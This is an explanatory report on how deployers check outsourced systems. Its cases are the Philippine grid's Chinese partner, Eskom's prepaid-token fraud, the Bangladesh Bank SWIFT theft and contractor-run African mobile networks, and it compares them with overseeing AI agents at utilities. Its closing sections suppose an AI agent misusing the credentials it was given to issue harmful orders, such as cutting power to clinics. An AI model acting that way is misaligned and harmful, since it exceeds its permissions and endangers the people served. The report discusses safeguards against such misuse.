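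The South China Morning Post reported that NGCP called the claim "baseless" and "purely speculative" and said its system had no connection to the internet. NGCP's chief executive described State Grid as a technical adviser. ISEAS (2019), a research institute in Singapore, notes that China's foreign ministry also rejected the concerns, and that the Philippine energy secretary, Alfonso Cusi, criticized NGCP for still keeping TransCo out of its transmission centers. Senator Risa Hontiveros then produced documents naming a Chinese national as NGCP's chief technical officer, according to a Philippine Senate press release (2019).

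The documents weaken NGCP's description of State Grid's role, because a chief technical officer does more than advise, but they don't show that anyone could operate the grid from abroad. Keeping TransCo out of the control centers is the more serious problem, because an engineer inside one could have checked it for outside connections.

The government eventually inspected NGCP but kept the findings confidential. According to GMA News, Senator Raffy Tulfo said the inspection had found a "vulnerability" and objected that it had covered only NGCP's facilities, not State Grid's in China. In May 2023, NGCP again told senators that China had no remote access and that only Filipinos operated its substations, according to *NGCP* (2023).

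Tulfo's objection is only partly right. Inspectors don't need to visit China to find a working connection, because one end of it has to be in the Philippines. They would find it much harder to rule out a hidden function in the grid's software that someone could activate later, and a trip to Beijing probably wouldn't settle that. The public record therefore doesn't establish whether China could shut down the grid.

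In January 2025, the Philippines' sovereign wealth fund agreed to buy 20% of a company with a large holding in NGCP. This could give the government influence on the board, but directors don't normally see who can log in to a control room. A more direct check would be to cut every outside connection and have Filipino staff run the grid alone for a week. This would show whether the country could manage without its foreign partner, though it would not find hidden code.

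### Eskom's prepaid tokens

South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, had a serious failure in a system that its state-owned electricity company, Eskom, controlled itself. Many households there pay for electricity in advance. Eskom's vending system turns each payment into a 20-digit token, which the customer types into the meter. The meter checks the token and adds the units. Most of these meters can't send information back, so a token generated without payment works as well as a real one.

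Criminals got past the security controls on Eskom's online vending system and generated prepaid electricity tokens in bulk, according to MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached*. The system dated from 2008. Eskom suspected some of its own staff and hired an outside IT company to investigate. It disclosed the breach in its annual results in December 2024, according to The Citizen's *Eskom takes action after breach of online vending system*.

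Eskom could not estimate its loss from illicit tokens because it did not know how many were in circulation, TechCentral reported. Eskom put total electricity theft in 2024 at 13.9 terawatt-hours, worth about R23 billion, but that figure also includes illegal connections and tampered meters.

Eskom could have examined its own system without an audit right. If the system logged every token, Eskom could have compared the tokens issued each day with the payments received. It could also have compared the electricity delivered to each suburb with the tokens sold there. The second comparison can't distinguish fake tokens from illegal connections, but it doesn't depend on records that a dishonest employee could alter. Similarly, bringing an agent in-house would give the utility in the clinic example more access to it, but wouldn't guarantee that anyone checked it.

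Eskom accounted for the breach by making it public, but it is less clear whether anyone was punished. In July 2025, BusinessTech's *Major corruption scandal hits Eskom* (2025) reported that the investigation was continuing and had implicated several former employees. The headline of Green Building Africa's *Eskom fights back against illegal prepaid electricity tokens but no arrests made* reported no arrests. Eskom said in January 2026 that there had been no new breaches, according to SAnews' *'No new breaches' on Eskom vending system* (2026). Paying customers or taxpayers will presumably bear any losses that Eskom can't recover.

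### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Bangladesh, a lower-middle-income country, keeps some of its foreign reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Its central bank, Bangladesh Bank, sends payment orders through SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative that carries payment messages but not the money itself.

In February 2016, hackers broke into Bangladesh Bank's computers and used its SWIFT connection to request payments of nearly $1 billion. According to *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016), the New York Fed first rejected 35 requests because they lacked required information. The hackers corrected the format and sent them again the same day. The Fed then blocked 30 and approved five, worth $101 million. One of the five, a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka, failed because the hackers had misspelled "foundation". The other four, worth $81 million,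 went to accounts in the Philippines.

The four payments were addressed to individuals, which was rare for Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. Some of the same names appeared among the 30 requests that the Fed had stopped for a sanctions review and only later recognized as possible fraud. On two consecutive days, the Fed also asked Bangladesh Bank what the payments were for, but such questions help only if they reach someone who can answer before the money leaves.

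### Three accounts of who was responsible

Bangladeshi police blamed SWIFT technicians who had connected a new payment system to the bank's SWIFT computers three months before the heist. According to Reuters' *Bangladesh Police Blame SWIFT for Mistakes That Allowed $81 Million Bank Heist* (2016), the police alleged that the technicians put these computers on the same network as about 5,000 others, installed no firewall, and left behind a wireless connection protected only by a simple password. The police gave no evidence, although a bank official confirmed that a USB port that should have been disabled was still active.

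SWIFT denied responsibility for any of these problems and said Bangladesh Bank was responsible for securing its own systems, "starting with basic password protection practices" (Finkle and Miglani, 2016, *SWIFT rejects Bangladeshi claims in cyber heist, police stand firm*). The same article reports that US investigators suspected at least one bank employee of helping the hackers, while Bangladeshi police said they had found no evidence against anyone.

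Bangladesh Bank also blamed the New York Fed. In an internal document obtained by Fortune (2016), the bank called the payments a "major lapse" by the Fed and considered a lawsuit. The Fed answered that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the orders, and that SWIFT and the Fed's clients were primarily responsible for preventing unauthorized transfers.

In a letter that Freshfields describes, the Fed said it had used a "commercially reasonable security procedure", a term from US payment law. A bank that follows such a procedure in good faith can generally leave the loss with its customer, unless the customer shows that the thief did not get in through the customer's own people or systems. Bangladesh Bank would find this very difficult to show with hackers inside its computers.

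This resembles the reversed rule from the earlier worked example, under which the customer bears the loss unless the supplier failed to take a precaution that a court can check. It gives Bangladesh Bank a strong reason to install a firewall. But if the supplier only has to check that an order came with valid credentials, it has less reason to check whether the order makes sense. A phone call before any large payment to an individual could have stopped all four transfers.

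SWIFT later made some of its customers' precautions easier to check by publishing mandatory security controls and requiring customers to report each year whether they comply. Other banks can ask to see a customer's answers before accepting its payments. A vendor of AI agents could similarly set minimum permissions and logging rules for deployers. Like SWIFT, though, the vendor would control the rules its customers have to follow.

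### Ten years in court

Bangladesh Bank's New York case mainly targets Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that received the money, and the New York Fed agreed to help Bangladesh Bank, according to Finextra's *New York Fed to help Bangladesh Bank in $81 million cybercrime suit*. Bangladesh Bank has not named SWIFT or the Fed as a defendant in the case.

A US federal court dismissed the first lawsuit in March 2020, according to BusinessWorld's *United States court dismisses Bangladesh Bank case vs RCBC, Bloomberry*. Bangladesh Bank then sued in a state court. RCBC argued that it had too little connection with New York, but New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2023) held that RCBC's repeated use of bank accounts there was enough. One allegation, which the court had not yet tested, was that RCBC let about $58 million leave the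 accounts and put a hold on the rest more than six hours after receiving instructions to stop payment.

In February 2024, an appeal court kept the case in New York, according to New York Appellate Digest (2024). The court also dismissed three of the claims and dropped four individual defendants, The Financial Express reported. Witnesses were still giving evidence in December 2025, according to a January 2026 order of the New York Supreme Court. In April, the Supreme Court sealed further documents, partly because Philippine law forbids publishing a regulator's correspondence about its investigations. The sealing prevents other banks from learning from the documents, though Bangladesh Bank can still read them.

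Proceedings in Dhaka have not recovered the money either. In September 2025, a court there ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025). The New Nation reported that police did not know whether RCBC had acknowledged the order. On 25 November 2026, police missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time, according to bdnews24.com (2026). Bangladesh has recovered about $15 million, less than a fifth of what reached the Philippines.

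### Mobile networks that equipment makers run

Many mobile operators in Africa pay equipment makers to run their networks as well as supply them. In 2011, Airtel gave Ericsson, Nokia Siemens Networks and Huawei contracts to manage its networks across the continent. It had already hired IBM to run its computer systems there.

When a telecom operator hires an equipment maker to run its network, the contractor typically watches for faults, sends repair crews, installs software and adjusts the radio settings that determine coverage. Some of the operator's engineers may move to the contractor. The operator usually keeps its license and customers, and still sets prices and the overall investment plan. This can be efficient because a contractor that runs networks in ten countries can afford specialists that one operator could not. But the operator's remaining staff may not know how to check the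 contractor's monthly reports.

Regulators can check a good deal from outside. They can drive around a city with test phones to measure coverage, speeds and dropped calls, then compare the results with the operator's figures. However, network-wide averages can hide long local outages. In a network of 1,000 sites, a target of 99.9% average availability allows a total of 720 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. One site could be down for the whole month, leaving a village with no signal, and the network would still meet the target if every other site stayed up.

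When quality is poor, the regulator usually pursues the license holder. In May 2012, Nigeria's regulator fined four operators, including Airtel, a total of 1.17 billion naira (about $7 million) for poor service. It did not have to decide whether an operator or its contractor had caused each dropped call, and the operators were left to recover what they could under their contracts. This arrangement is good for customers as long as the operator knows enough to find out what went wrong.

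Equipment makers now want AI agents to do some of this work. Huawei introduced a language model for telecoms in February 2024, with assistants for engineers and agents for particular tasks. The launch doesn't show how much authority an African operator has given such an agent, or who would pay if it changed the wrong setting. An operator with an older contract should check whether its contractor may introduce an agent without permission, because a contract that specifies only the quality of service may allow it. A regulator could require operators to report which systems can change live settings without human approval, a question that also comes up in the operational-technology guidance for utilities.

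### Suing a foreign vendor

Deployers in lower-income countries often have to pursue a foreign vendor under foreign law, before arbitrators in another country. Under the contract for Kenya's health platform, for example, disputes go to London. The advantage of arbitration is that awards are easier to enforce abroad, because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which generally requires their courts to enforce foreign awards. An order from a national court may have little effect abroad, as the Dhaka confiscation order suggests.

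Legal costs can still make a good claim worthless. Suppose the utility has a $1,000,000 claim against a foreign integrator, with no liability cap. If it has a 60% chance of winning and, after winning, a 50% chance of collecting, the claim is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $300,000. If lawyers and arbitrators cost $300,000 and the utility can't recover these costs, it gains nothing on average. With the $100,000 cap in the earlier example, the utility would lose money even if it were certain to win.

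In 2003, when Tanzania was a low-income country, the public water authority in Dar es Salaam hired City Water, a company with British and German backers, to run the city's water supply. International lenders had made a private operator a condition of their funding for the system. The government ended the contract in 2005 after poor performance, and a tribunal later awarded the authority about £3 million. But City Water had been created for this contract, so the award was worth only what the authority could collect from it.

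City Water's foreign parent brought a separate claim against Tanzania under an investment treaty. In 2008, the tribunal found that Tanzania had broken the treaty in the way it removed the company, but awarded no damages because these breaches had not caused the loss. A government with good reasons to dismiss a vendor may therefore still face years of litigation over how it did so. Lender conditions can also leave a government that needs the loan with little choice about using a private operator or accepting international arbitration.

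Arbitration can also leave a government owing large sums. In 2017, a London tribunal ordered Nigeria to pay $6.6 billion to Process & Industrial Developments, which had agreed to build a gas-processing plant but never built it. With interest, the award had grown to about $11 billion by 2023, when the High Court in London ruled that the company had obtained it by fraud. Nigeria avoided paying, but only after years of legal work that a municipal utility could not afford.

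Recovering money from abroad is harder than securing it in advance, so the utility could require a guarantee from a local bank before signing. The bank would pay when the utility makes a valid demand, without waiting for a tribunal. If a $500,000 guarantee costs the integrator 2% a year, the integrator will probably add that $10,000 to its price. The utility may find this worthwhile, but an integrator will worry about unjustified demands, and a small one may be unable to get the guarantee.

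### Checking equipment and checking a model

Engineers can use meters to check much of what an outside firm does to a power grid. If 100 megawatt-hours enter a substation and 95 leave, the meters show a loss of five whoever runs the control room. A meter that is accurate today will probably still be accurate next month. A utility has no comparable way to measure what an AI agent does. It can count the agent's disconnection orders, but it has to examine the accounts to know which orders were wrong, and tests from last month may not apply if the model has changed since.

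| System | What can the customer measure independently? | What can change out of sight? | What is the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Electricity entering and leaving each area | Control software and remote access | Engineers operate equipment by hand |
| Mobile network | Coverage, speed and dropped calls | Settings and software updates | Another operator's network |
| Payment network | Each order, recipient and amount | Security of the computers sending orders | Confirmation by phone |
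| AI agent | Actions, complaints and a sample of decisions | Model, instructions and filters | Staff or a second model |

Modern grids and mobile networks also run on software that their vendors update, so the distinction is not absolute. The Philippine senators faced nearly the same difficulty as someone testing a model, because inspecting the system on one day could not rule out everything it might do later. But the grid's software works through physical equipment, and engineers can often disconnect the software and operate the switches by hand.

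The Bangladesh theft is the closest comparison to an agent misusing its permissions. The thieves' payment orders had valid credentials and, on the second attempt, the right format. An agent's harmful orders will usually have both from the start, because the deployer gave it the credentials. Authentication therefore does not stop them, which is another reason to have a separate program like the one that blocks orders to disconnect clinics.

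Manual fallback can also work for AI agents, but only if the deployer maintains it. The Philippines expected to restore power within two days because it still had people who could operate the grid. If an agent handles all of a utility's disconnections and reconnections for five years, the staff who knew how to reconnect a clinic may have left. The utility could have its clerks process these orders without the agent for one week each year and time how long they take to restore power.
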